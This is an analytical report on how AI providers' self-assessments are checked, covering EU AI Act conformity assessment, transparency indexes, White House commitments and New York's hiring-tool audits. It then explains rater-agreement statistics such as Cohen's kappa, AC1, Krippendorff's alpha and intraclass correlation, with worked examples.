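The EU's AI Act makes self-assessment the normal legal route to market for many high-risk systems. Before putting such a system on the market, its provider, roughly the organisation that develops it and markets it under its own name, must establish that it meets requirements on matters such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy. *Article 43* of the Act sets out whether the provider itself or a notified body, an independent assessment organisation approved by national authorities, carries out this conformity assessment.

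| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Obligations apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Used in critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, or justice and democratic processes | The provider alone | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics | The provider or a notified body if the provider has fully applied the official technical standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
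| Part of a product under certain EU safety laws, such as a medical device | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

The dates come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The obligations for systems in the first two rows had been due to start on 2 August 2026. Lawmakers postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A type of system already on the market by the new date can generally stay there without an assessment until its design changes significantly.

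Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* (2024) reproduces the three checks that make up internal control under the Act. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the legal requirements, and examines its technical documentation to assess whether the AI system complies. It also verifies that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after launch match that documentation. Because the provider also wrote the documentation, an error in it can pass through all three checks.

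An earlier self-assessment can make these checks unnecessary. A provider whose system falls within a listed area may conclude that it poses no significant risk of harm and is therefore not high-risk. The provider must document this conclusion before launch and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendment still requires registration, but with less information. As in the Human Brain Project survey, the respondent decides whether the harder questions apply, but here national authorities can request the assessment and review the decision.

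The amended EU AI Act addresses cases where an organisation lacks the knowledge to answer accurately. Providers that build a supplier's model or component into a high-risk system must have a written agreement with that supplier on the information and technical access they need to comply with the Act. This rule does not cover free and open-source components, unless they are general-purpose models. Some deployers, including public bodies, must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights, and the Commission's AI Office must develop a template questionnaire for them.

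Lawmakers justified internal control largely by outside certifiers' limited capacity to assess AI systems. The European Commission's *Recital 125*, in the Act's preamble, acknowledges that the complexity and risks of these systems make third-party assessment important. It limits such assessment "at least in an initial phase" because professional certifiers are experienced in product safety and the risks here are different in nature. A certifier who knows how to test a lift may not know how to test a program that ranks job applicants. When the Commission proposed the law in 2021, it also expected strong enforcement after launch to compensate for the lighter check beforehand. The delay in setting up national authorities is therefore serious, because they would have to detect false answers.

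Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021), in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, called for the proposed AI Act to use verifiable criteria instead of vague concepts and to strengthen the institutional safeguards around internal checks. Berendt, Danos and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*, go further and call for mandatory independent audits of all high-risk systems. They argue that providers have a conflict of interest, and that the Act leaves them to assess themselves in areas where fundamental rights are most at stake. They also say that large companies dominate the committees that write the technical standards, while civil society groups often attend only as observers. A provider may therefore be checking itself against a standard written largely by its own industry.

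Berendt and colleagues give two examples in which, they write, internal evaluations neither detected nor disclosed harm. The city of Rotterdam's system for detecting welfare fraud disproportionately targeted people on low incomes, and journalists helped to expose it. The second example, a lawsuit over the American company Workday's software for screening job applicants, is weaker than they suggest. They treat a court's conditional certification as confirmation that the software had discriminatory effects, but such a ruling only allows people to pursue a claim as a group.

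Examples of this kind show that internal checks can miss serious harm, but they don't show how often this happens, because a fault that a company finds and repairs before launch usually causes no scandal and makes no news. Two of the nine authors also work for TÜV Informationstechnik, a testing company that could gain business from compulsory audits. That does not refute the argument about conflicts of interest, but it shows that auditors have interests too. Berendt and colleagues accept that an outside audit cannot guarantee a safe system.

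The Commission could extend third-party assessment to the areas in the first row of the table without a new law. It must first consider how well internal control has prevented or reduced risks and whether notified bodies have the capacity to take over. Since the obligations do not begin until December 2027, the Commission will have no direct evidence of how well internal control works before then.

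## What outside checks of self-reports have found

Outsiders have checked what some large AI developers and New York employers report about themselves. Such a check can establish three things. Suppose a company that sells hiring software reports that it tests the software for bias. A checker who finds this statement on the company's website has confirmed only that the company made it. A checker with access to the test logs can confirm that staff run the tests. To learn whether the tests work, a checker has to find out whether they catch real bias and whether the company then fixes it.

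Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check companies against standards of good practice as well as against their own claims, because confirming a trivial claim, such as "we thought about safety before deploying this system", is of little use.

### Three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores the developers of foundation models, large AI models on which many products are built. Researchers from Stanford, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology give a developer one point for each of 100 yes-or-no indicators it meets. The indicators include whether the developer discloses how much energy it used to train its main model and which outside parties it hired to evaluate the model's risks. Two researchers score each indicator separately. They agree in 85% to 89% of cases and settle the rest by discussion.

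A point means that the company has made a sufficiently specific disclosure. The researchers do not inspect training records or data centres. The index is therefore mainly a check that companies have given an answer, and its method of collecting the answers has changed:

| Edition | Companies scored | Who gathered the evidence | How companies could contest scores | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
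| 2023 | 10 | The researchers, from public sources | Two weeks to object, citing only information that was already public | 37 |
| 2024 | 14 | The companies | Several weeks of emails and video meetings, with new disclosures allowed | 58 |
| 2025 | 13 | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six | One week for a first response, often followed by emails and meetings | 41 |

For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues asked companies to report on themselves, partly because their earlier search for information online had taken a lot of work and could have missed documents. Of the 19 developers they contacted, 14 submitted reports. On average, each disclosed information on 16.6 indicators that had not been public before, which added 14.2 points to its score. Without those points, the average score would have been about 44, so new disclosures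 accounted for most of its rise from 37 in the previous edition to 58. Gains varied widely among the eight developers in both editions. OpenAI gained 1 point, while AI21 Labs gained 50.

New information can be wrong. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, reported that it had trained its model on 1,024 graphics processors for 74 days, for a total of 910,000 processor-hours. But that many processors running continuously for 74 days would total about 1.8 million processor-hours. The processors may have been idle half the time, or one of the figures may be a mistake. Bommasani and colleagues repeat the figures without explaining the difference, and outsiders would need Writer's records to tell which number is right.

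Companies can also underreport what they disclose. In 2023 the researchers found several disclosures in companies' documents that the companies had not thought good enough for a point. Under the 2024 method, a company that overlooked its own documents lost the point, because the researchers took its report at face value. The researchers also told each company to choose its most significant model to report on but could not check that it had, so a company could have picked the model it was most open about.

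The fall from 58 to 41 in 2025 cannot be attributed only to companies becoming more secretive. The researchers also scored a different group of companies, replaced more than half of the indicators, made others stricter and kept only nine unchanged. Some companies did withdraw information. For example, OpenAI named its supplier of computing power in 2024 but not in 2025.

### What companies gained by contesting their scores

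In 2023, eight of the ten companies contested scores. On average, they contested 8.75 scores each and gained 1.25 points. Since they could cite only information that was already public, this gain roughly measures what the researchers had missed or misread. Many objections rested on misunderstandings of what an indicator meant.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies clarified, corrected or updated their answers on an average of 18.9 indicators after seeing their first scores. Scores rose by an average of 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained the most, rising 19 points from 47 to 66. Companies could now improve the answers themselves, so the average gain combines corrections of the researchers' mistakes with better disclosure by the companies. The almost eightfold increase in that gain therefore doesn't show that the researchers had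 become that much more careless.

Letting companies respond is fair and corrects errors, but a company has little reason to report a point it did not deserve. Suppose the researchers wrongly withhold four points from a company and wrongly award it four others, so its total is right. If the company then gets only the missing points corrected, its total will be four points too high. The researchers did change a few scores to apply the same standard to every company, which could correct some of these errors. Rechecking a random sample of the awarded points would give an estimate of how many remain.

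### Why companies that wrote their own reports scored higher

The seven companies that prepared their own reports in 2025 scored more than twice as high, on average, as the other six:

| Who prepared the report | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| The company | IBM 95, Writer 72, AI21 Labs 66, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, Meta 31 | 54.1 |
| The researchers | Anthropic 46, DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26, Mistral 18, Midjourney 14, xAI 14 | 25.0 |

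Part of the gap probably reflects effort. A company can release facts that no outsider could find, such as an organisation chart of the teams that built the model. Of the 34 indicators on data, computing power and other inputs, 59% earned a point only in reports that companies had prepared. IBM accounts for some of this, as it was the only company to score on all 34. It also followed the instructions closely, and almost every answer it gave had the same format as the example of a satisfactory answer that the researchers had sent out. A high score can therefore depend partly on how well a company fills in the form.

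The companies that wrote reports may also be more open in general. To test this, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that a company can satisfy only by releasing something the researchers could find themselves, such as its code or model. All 13 companies satisfied two of the six. Of the other four, companies that prepared their own reports satisfied 2.6 on average, and the others 1.5. This suggests that some of the gap is real, but four indicators and 13 companies are too few to show how much.

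Finally, companies chose whether to take part, and those that expected a poor score had a reason to decline. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. One company declined because it was too busy, and another because it did not see itself as an AI developer. A third considered this kind of transparency inappropriate for companies that sell to other businesses, although the three highest scorers all sell to other businesses.

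Those three companies also account for most of the gap. The other four that wrote their own reports average 36.5, and Anthropic scored higher than any of those four. The researchers prepared Anthropic's report, but they discussed it with the company at length.

Anthropic and Mistral had written their own reports in 2024, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison. Anthropic's score fell by 5 points, about as much as Google's, though Google continued to write its own report. Mistral's fell by 37, but Mistral had also replaced a model anyone could download with one it did not release for download. Neither case isolates the effect of who writes the report. To isolate it, the researchers could prepare reports on all 13 companies from public sources and compare seven of them with the companies' own versions.

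### Sixteen companies' commitments to the White House

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House on AI safety, security and public trust. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* assesses the companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators excerpted from these commitments, counting only evidence published by the end of 2024.

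The companies satisfied 53% of the indicators on average. OpenAI did best with 25 of the 30, and Apple did worst with four, although it had signed a year after the first group. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, had the six highest scores and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to run it. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, according to the paper's text. The average for this commitment is either 17% or 23%, depending on whether the software company Palantir scored zero, as stated in the text, or received full marks, as shown in the table of scores.

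A zero means only that the researchers found no sufficient public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company might keep its security measures secret to avoid helping thieves, or be unable to reveal what it had shared with a government.

A zero is stronger evidence of poor security when more of the companies with good security publish what they do. Suppose 80 of 100 companies guard their model weights well, but only 20 of those describe how. The researchers would give 80 companies a zero, and 60 of them would have good security. A zero would therefore lower the chance that a company has good security only from 80% to 75%. If 60 of the 80 well-guarded companies published a description, 40 companies would get a zero, and the chance that one of them has good security would be 50%.

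A zero is therefore more worrying for a practice that companies have good reason to publicise. Eight companies scored zero on the commitment to reward outsiders who report flaws in AI systems, although such a scheme can hardly work if outsiders have never heard of it.

Later disclosures about model weights also show why a company's silence is weak evidence that it lacks security measures. Wan and colleagues found that 8 of the 13 companies in the 2025 index disclosed how they prevent theft or unauthorised release of their weights. The researchers credit the index with prompting some of these disclosures, and those companies may have had the measures before they were asked. The two studies scored different companies by different criteria, so their figures are not directly comparable.

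Researchers can also overlook public evidence. For the six companies without their own reports in 2025, Wan and colleagues had people and an AI agent search for relevant information. The agent found information the people had missed for an average of 13 indicators per company, and the people found information the agent had missed for 8. The agent also returned irrelevant material, so experts still had to review its findings. The White House researchers used an AI search tool alongside their own reading and acknowledge that their collection of sources was not exhaustive.

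Some points in the White House study were too easy to earn. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them, but half made no models that produce either and mostly passed automatically. All 16 companies earned a point for joining a forum for sharing information because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Membership did not show that a company had shared anything about risks, so the researchers scored such sharing separately, and only seven companies earned that point.

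The researchers also compared some companies' accounts of how they had kept their promises with the wording of the commitments. Meta and Salesforce both cited real activities but interpreted the commitments generously. Meta counted public documents about its models as sharing information with governments and other companies. The researchers credited those documents under public reporting, but required information sharing to go beyond what was already public. Salesforce cited its programme of rewards for finding security flaws, but didn't specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

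### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish evidence, but much still depends on what they report about themselves. The law took effect in July 2023 and covers software that helps decide whom to hire or promote. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that employers must have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year, publish the results and tell candidates they use it. Employers that don't comply face civil penalties.

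An employer first has to decide whether the law applies to it. The final version covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and some employers say theirs do not, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*. An employer whose recruiters glance at the software's ranking before choosing whom to interview could argue that the law applies or that it doesn't.

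Few large companies have published an audit. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected every one they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, or roughly ten companies. Some of the others may have had no tool that the law covers, and some may have decided in good faith that it did not apply to theirs, so they did not necessarily break the law.

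The state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, audited New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential cases that the department had missed, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

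The word "potential" matters because an auditor's finding is not a legal ruling. The 32 companies also can't represent all employers in the city unless the department chose them at random. But both teams examined the same companies, so the discrepancy does not depend on how they were chosen. It shows that a checker can miss most of what a second checker finds. The department's review found one problem among the 32 companies, which would have falsely reassured anyone who knew only that result. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 report and criticised inaccurate reviews and poor handling of complaints.

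The department had particular difficulty when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not publish an audit, according to a newsletter from the comptroller that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. New York's approach rewarded concealment, because an employer that stayed silent could escape notice. The White House researchers instead gave a company no point if it published nothing, which risks marking down a company that does the right thing without publishing it.

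Complaints are a poor remedy because applicants often don't know software has screened them. An inspector needs information that the employer doesn't control. The inspector could, for example, ask the makers of hiring software which of their customers recruit in New York.

Published audits are also narrow in scope. The law requires a disparate impact study, which compares a tool's results across groups, and *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that this study covers only race and gender. A tool could pass while rejecting older applicants unfairly or picking poor candidates from every group. Even this limited comparison is difficult because many employers don't record the race and gender of most applicants. Gerchick et al. mention that some auditors who have done this work argue that the audits are not full evaluations of hiring tools.

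### New York City's own AI tools

The comptroller has also examined how the city oversees its agencies' use of AI. His first audit covered January 2019 to November 2022 and a sample of agencies including the police and the departments of education and buildings. It described the city's approach as incomplete and ad hoc. A follow-up in 2026 found that the city had only partly carried out his recommendations, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). The city had defined AI and started to assess the risks of its tools, but some of the assessments were voluntary. It still relied on agencies to report which AI tools they used and had no complete inventory.

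The city replied that its March 2026 annual report had documented a record number of tools. That could mean agencies had become better at reporting or that they were using more AI. Without a complete inventory, nobody can calculate what share of tools the agencies leave out. Canada's federal register has the same weakness.

An auditor could estimate the share of tools that agencies fail to report by making a second list from a different source. Suppose agencies report 60 tools and the auditor finds 40 in purchasing records, 30 of which the agencies also reported. The agencies have then reported 75% of the tools the auditor found. If they also reported 75% of the tools the auditor did not find, the total is about 80. The true total is probably higher, because a large and expensive system is likely to appear on both lists, while a free chatbot that staff use informally may appear on neither.

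### Evidence that practices work

Checks based on public documents rarely show whether a practice works, because companies publish little about it. In the 2025 Transparency Index, 12 of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, which also help to sell the models. Eight described the safeguards they built into their models during the later stages of training. Only three, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI, published tests of how well those safeguards worked, and none released enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests.

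The Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, found a similar imbalance when it reviewed more than 150 documents on 13 developers. According to *Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026), the public now knows more than ever about how people use AI models and how the models might affect jobs, but not how common harms and serious incidents are. A company can truthfully report that it has a procedure for handling incidents without disclosing how many have occurred.

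Even a confirmed practice may do little good if the company undermines it elsewhere. In the White House study, Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, two organisations that fight child abuse. The researchers awarded the point even though they noted that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They gave credit for any constructive step because the commitment did not define what protecting children would require. The point is therefore evidence of the partnerships, but not that they have made children safer.

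Employees are sometimes the only people who know that a published answer is misleading. Brundage and colleagues therefore see legal protection for whistleblowers as a complement to audits. They argue that a company is less likely to make a false statement if its staff can safely report it to a government agency.

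## How agreement between raters is measured

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases in which two raters give the same answer. It is easy to calculate, but it includes matches that happen by chance. Suppose two people check whether 100 suppliers have a safety policy, and without reading anything, each ticks "yes" at random for 90 of them. Both will tick "yes" for about 81% of the suppliers and "no" for about 1%, so they will agree on about 82%. If each ticked "yes" for only half the suppliers, they would agree on about 50%. An agreement rate of 82% can therefore be a good result only if chance alone would produce a much lower rate.

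### Cohen's kappa

In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a coefficient that corrects for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often the raters would match if each kept the same proportions of "yes" and "no" but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. The two people who ticked boxes at random get a kappa of 0.

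The Foundation Model Transparency Index, with its two separate scorers, provides a real example. For the 2023 edition, Stanford CRFM reports that their scores matched in 85.2% of 1,000 cases and that kappa was 0.67. Rearranging the formula gives the chance agreement:

(0.852 − 0.67) / (1 − 0.67) = 0.55, or 55%.

This is plausible, because the companies' final scores averaged 37 out of 100. Two researchers who awarded points at random at that rate would agree in 0.37² + 0.63² = 53% of cases. Chance alone would have produced about 55% agreement, leaving 45 percentage points to gain by reading the evidence. The researchers gained 30 of those 45 points, for a kappa of 0.67.

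Kappa does not show why raters disagree. In the 2023 index, the usual reasons were that one researcher had overlooked relevant information or that the two interpreted an indicator differently. A more thorough search would fix the first problem, and a clearer rubric would fix the second. Differences in interpretation may have mattered more, because agreement hardly changed in the 2024 edition, at 85.3%, even though companies supplied the evidence that year and researchers had less to overlook.

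Agreement rose to 89.4% in 2025, with 138 disagreements in 1,300 cases. Wan and colleagues don't report a kappa, but the companies' scores averaged about 31 before they responded, which implies chance agreement of about 57% and a kappa of roughly 0.75. The researchers had also rewritten many indicators, so the rise may not mean that they scored more carefully. For example, an old indicator gave a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one. Its replacement requires a list of the capabilities that the developer specifically optimised for late in training, which leaves less room for interpretation.

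All these figures describe the researchers' first scores. The researchers settled on the published scores in the discussions that followed, and the reliability of those scores is unknown. To measure it, a second pair of researchers would have to score the same companies, settle their own disagreements and compare their final scores with the published ones.

### When nearly all ratings are the same

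Kappa can be very low even when raters usually agree. A clear case comes from Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*. They tested an AI system that was to answer Icelanders' questions about the European Union before a referendum in August 2026. Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed its answers, giving a yes or no on each of seven criteria. More than one student reviewed 82 of the 449 answers, and agreement on those was as follows:

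| Criterion | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | 65.9% | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Factually accurate | 75.6% | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Sources relevant | 75.6% | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| No hallucinations | 73.5% | −0.21 | 0.66 |
| Appropriate scope | 87.8% | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Language quality | 77.2% | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| Publishable with minor edits | 63.0% | 0.22 | 0.29 |

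Fleiss' kappa extends kappa to more than two raters. The reviewers agreed about 74% of the time on hallucinations, which are things the AI made up. Kappa is negative because they judged nearly all answers to be free of hallucinations, which raises the agreement expected by chance to about 78%. The same effect explains why accuracy and relevance of sources have identical raw agreement but different kappas, since chance agreement was about 65% for accuracy and 52% for sources.

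An invented table shows how this happens. Two reviewers check 100 answers:

| | Reviewer 2: no hallucination | Reviewer 2: hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer 1: no hallucination** | 74 | 13 |
| **Reviewer 1: hallucination** | 13 | 0 |

Two raters check 100 answers for hallucinations and agree on 74, all of which both mark as clean. Each rater marks 87 answers as clean overall, so chance agreement is 0.87² + 0.13² = 77.4%, and kappa is (0.74 − 0.774) / (1 − 0.774), or about −0.15. If the 74 matches had instead been 37 clean answers and 37 hallucinations, with the disagreements still split evenly, raw agreement would be the same, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa 0.48.

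Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, it tends to appear when one of two outcomes makes up more than about 60% of cases. The statistician Kilem Gwet's alternative coefficient, AC1, has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. On a yes/no question where a share *q* of the verdicts are "yes", AC1 sets chance agreement at 2*q*(1 − *q*). This is at most 50% and shrinks as one answer becomes more common. In the invented table, chance agreement is 23%, which gives an AC1 of 0.66, the same as in the Icelandic study.

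Einarsson and colleagues rely mainly on AC1 because it does not drop sharply when ratings are lopsided. AC1 does reflect how often reviewers reach the same verdict. But the invented reviewers flag 26 answers between them and never the same one, so someone trying to identify hallucinations would have no case that both reviewers confirmed. The negative kappa signals this problem, whereas an AC1 of 0.66 looks reassuring. The Icelandic figures are so close to the invented ones that the real reviewers probably agreed on few hallucinations, if any. When one verdict is rare, evaluators should count separately how often raters agree on it.

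A report of rater agreement should include more than one figure. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), a study in which AI models judged the safety of other models' answers, gives raw agreement alongside two coefficients that correct for chance agreement. *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to measures of data quality in medical AI, recommends reporting percentage agreement and a confidence interval with every kappa.

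Only 82 answers in the Icelandic study had a second reviewer, so the 74% agreement rate has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points. The evidence is weaker still for the study's main finding, that reviewers objected to at least one source in 35% of the answers based on a web search. Two reviewers independently flagged a source in only six answers, too few to estimate how reliable the flags are, so a second reviewer might not have objected to the answers counted in the 35%.

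### Krippendorff's alpha

Kappa in its basic form treats every mismatch alike. On a five-point scale, scores of 5 and 4 count as a disagreement just as much as scores of 5 and 1. This is a serious drawback for stakeholder ratings, which often use such scales. Suppose a developer, a user and a domain expert each score four AI systems from 1 to 5:

| System | Developer | User | Expert | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
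| A | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| **Average** | **4** | **2.75** | **2.25** | **3** |

No two raters give any system the same score, so percentage agreement is zero. But all three rank A highest and D lowest, counting ties.

Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, takes the size of each disagreement into account:

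alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement).

Observed disagreement is the average distance between two scores for the same system. Expected disagreement is the average distance between any two scores in the table, whichever systems they belong to. *K-Alpha Calculator* explains that the definition of distance depends on the type of data. For unranked categories, it depends only on whether the two ratings match. For a ranked scale, it depends on how far apart the ratings are in rank order. For numerical scores, it is the squared difference.

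If the steps from 1 to 5 are equal, the three scores for system A differ by 1, 1 and 2 points. The squares of these differences are 1, 1 and 4, which average 2. Each of the other systems also averages 2, so observed disagreement is 2. The average squared difference across all 66 pairs of scores in the table is 2.55. Alpha is therefore 1 − 2/2.55 = 0.21, which is only a little better than chance.

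Alpha can also be negative, which means that scores for the same item differ more than scores picked at random. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), alpha was −0.20 for one of the qualities that psychiatrists scored.

Alpha's main advantage is that it works with any number of raters and any type of scale, and can handle missing ratings. *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* adds that at least two raters must have assessed each item, so items with only one rating are dropped. In the Icelandic study, that would exclude 367 of the 449 answers. For unordered categories with no missing ratings, alpha and Fleiss' kappa give similar results. They differ slightly because alpha adjusts expected disagreement for the actual number of ratings, while Fleiss' kappa treats the sample as infinitely large.

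Caban sets out rules for choosing between these coefficients. The table below combines them with the usual role of the intraclass correlation:

| Ratings | Suitable coefficient |
|---|---|
| The same two raters, plain categories | Cohen's kappa |
| The same two raters, ranked scale | Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, or alpha |
| Three or more raters per item, plain categories | Fleiss' kappa |
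| Three or more raters per item, ranked scale | Alpha |
| Missing ratings, or a varying number of raters per item | Alpha |
| Numerical scores, with every rater scoring every item | Intraclass correlation |

Caban warns that evaluators often use Cohen's kappa where it does not apply, for example when three AI models score the helpfulness of the same responses from 1 to 5. Software will still produce a number, with no sign that anything is wrong.

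### Intraclass correlation

Alpha does not show how the raters disagree. An alpha of 0.21 could mean that they rank the systems differently, or that they rank them alike but some raters give every system higher scores. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, can distinguish the two. It is the share of variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between the things rated. Calculating it begins with dividing the variation in the table into parts.

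Mondal, Candel and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Intervals and Sample Size for the ICC in Two‐Way ANOVA Models*, write each score as a sum:

score = overall average + system effect + rater effect + residual.

The system effect is how far the system's average lies above or below the overall average of 3, and the rater effect is the same for the rater's average. Adding both effects to the overall average gives the predicted score, and the residual is the actual score minus the predicted one. For example, system A is 1 point above average and the developer scores 1 point above average, so the predicted score is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. The developer gave A a 5, so the residual is 0. For the user's score of system C, the prediction is 3 + 0 − 0.25 = 2.75. The user gave it a 2, so the residual is −0.75.

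The next step is to square these effects and add them up over all 12 scores. Dividing each sum by its degrees of freedom, the number of values that can vary independently, gives a mean square:

| Source of variation | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | 3 × (1² + 0² + 0² + 1²) = 6 | 4 − 1 = 3 | 2 |
| Raters | 4 × (1² + 0.25² + 0.75²) = 6.5 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 3.25 |
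| Residual | 1.5 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 0.25 |

Three-quarters of the residual sum comes from system C, which the expert scored higher than B and the user scored lower.

A mean square is not yet a clean measure of its source. Even if the four systems were equally good, residual variation would make their averages differ a little. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, show how to remove this part. One subtracts the residual mean square and divides by the number of scores behind each average, which is three for a system and four for a rater:

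| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | (2 − 0.25) / 3 = 0.58 | 37% |
| Raters | (3.25 − 0.25) / 4 = 0.75 | 47% |
| Residual | 0.25 | 16% |
| **Total** | **1.58** | **100%** |

Almost half the variation therefore comes from who did the scoring, and only about a third from differences between the systems.

The ICC comes in two main versions. The consistency version ignores differences in the raters' overall levels, while the absolute agreement version counts them as error:

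- consistency = 0.58 / (0.58 + 0.25) = 0.70;
- absolute agreement = 0.58 / (0.58 + 0.75 + 0.25) = 0.37.

These raters put the systems in nearly the same order but differ in how high they score them. Liljequist and colleagues treat a consistency value well above the agreement value as a sign that some raters score systematically higher than others, and they recommend reporting both values. They also describe a check that divides the rater mean square by the residual mean square, which here gives 3.25 / 0.25 = 13. If the three raters were equally severe, a ratio that high would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

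Which version matters depends on how an organisation will use the scores. If it wants to buy the best of the four systems and the same three people have scored them all, consistency matters, because a lenient rater raises every system's score equally. If it requires a score of at least 3, it needs absolute agreement, because the developer would pass all four systems, the user only A and B, and the expert only A and C.

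Absolute agreement also matters when different people score different systems, as when each company assesses its own product. The developer and the expert each scored B one point above D, and no rater who scored both systems put D above B. Yet if only the expert had scored B and only the developer had scored D, D would have scored higher, by 3 to 2.

If the organisation averages the three raters' scores, the parts of the variance that come from raters and from the residual shrink to a third, so the absolute agreement of the average is

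0.58 / (0.58 + (0.75 + 0.25)/3) = 0.64.

By the same formula, the organisation would need to average the scores of seven raters to exceed 0.80. This assumes that it draws the raters at random from one large pool, since averaging does not remove a bias that they all share. When the same three people have scored every system and the aim is to rank the systems, the relevant figure is the consistency of the raters' average, also called Cronbach's alpha, which is 0.88 here.

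The same 12 scores give an ICC of 0.37, 0.64, 0.70 or 0.88, depending on which form is used. Anyone who reports an ICC should therefore state the form, since an evaluator can choose the one that makes agreement look strongest.

### Why the coefficients are unstable

Four systems and three raters are enough to show the arithmetic but far too few for a reliable estimate. Under the usual assumption that the effects are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the consistency of 0.70 runs from about 0.07 to 0.97, so the raters' true consistency could be anywhere from almost none to almost perfect.

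Scoring more systems helps, but the small number of raters still limits the estimate of absolute agreement. The three people provide only three examples of how severe a rater can be, however many systems they score. If one of them is unusually lenient, the estimate of how much raters differ will be far off.

Mondal and colleagues tested this with simulated ratings, using up to 100 subjects and eight raters. When the variance between raters was at least as large as the residual variance, the confidence interval for a true agreement of 0.70 was always at least 0.2 wide on average. Even a large study could be unable to tell 0.60 from 0.80. In the invented table, the variance between raters is three times the residual variance. Mondal and colleagues expect this ratio to be below 1 in most applications, but they base this on earlier reliability studies, not on ratings by developers, users and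 experts, who have different interests in the result.

A narrow range of quality also lowers the coefficients. Suppose the organisation had already chosen A and rejected D, and asked only how consistently the raters score B and C. Nobody has changed a score, but both systems average 3, so the mean square for systems is 0. The residual mean square becomes 0.5, and consistency falls from 0.70 to

(0 − 0.5) / (0 + 2 × 0.5) = −0.50.

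A share of variance cannot be negative. Liljequist and colleagues explain that a negative value is a poor estimate, which can occur by chance when there are few subjects. A larger sample would not remove the underlying problem, which is that the less the systems differ, the larger the share of the variation that comes from the raters. An ICC therefore describes a set of raters applied to a particular range of systems. A rubric that works well on a mixed group of products may be of little use for choosing between three strong finalists.

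The low kappa for hallucinations has a similar cause. If nearly every answer is free of hallucinations, the answers vary so little that a few disagreements between reviewers can make kappa low.

### What counts as good agreement

Researchers often attach labels to these coefficients. Stanford CRFM describes the 2023 index's kappa of 0.67 as "substantial" agreement, following a scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch published in 1977. Common cut-offs for Krippendorff's alpha are stricter. *Agreement Between Novice Visual Assessment and Classifications Derived from Markerless Motion Capture* reports that data below 0.67 may be too unreliable for conclusions, data from 0.67 to 0.80 support tentative ones, and data from 0.80 count as reliable. Kappa and alpha are nearly the same when two raters answer every yes/no question, so the index's result is barely good enough for tentative conclusions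 by the alpha cut-offs.

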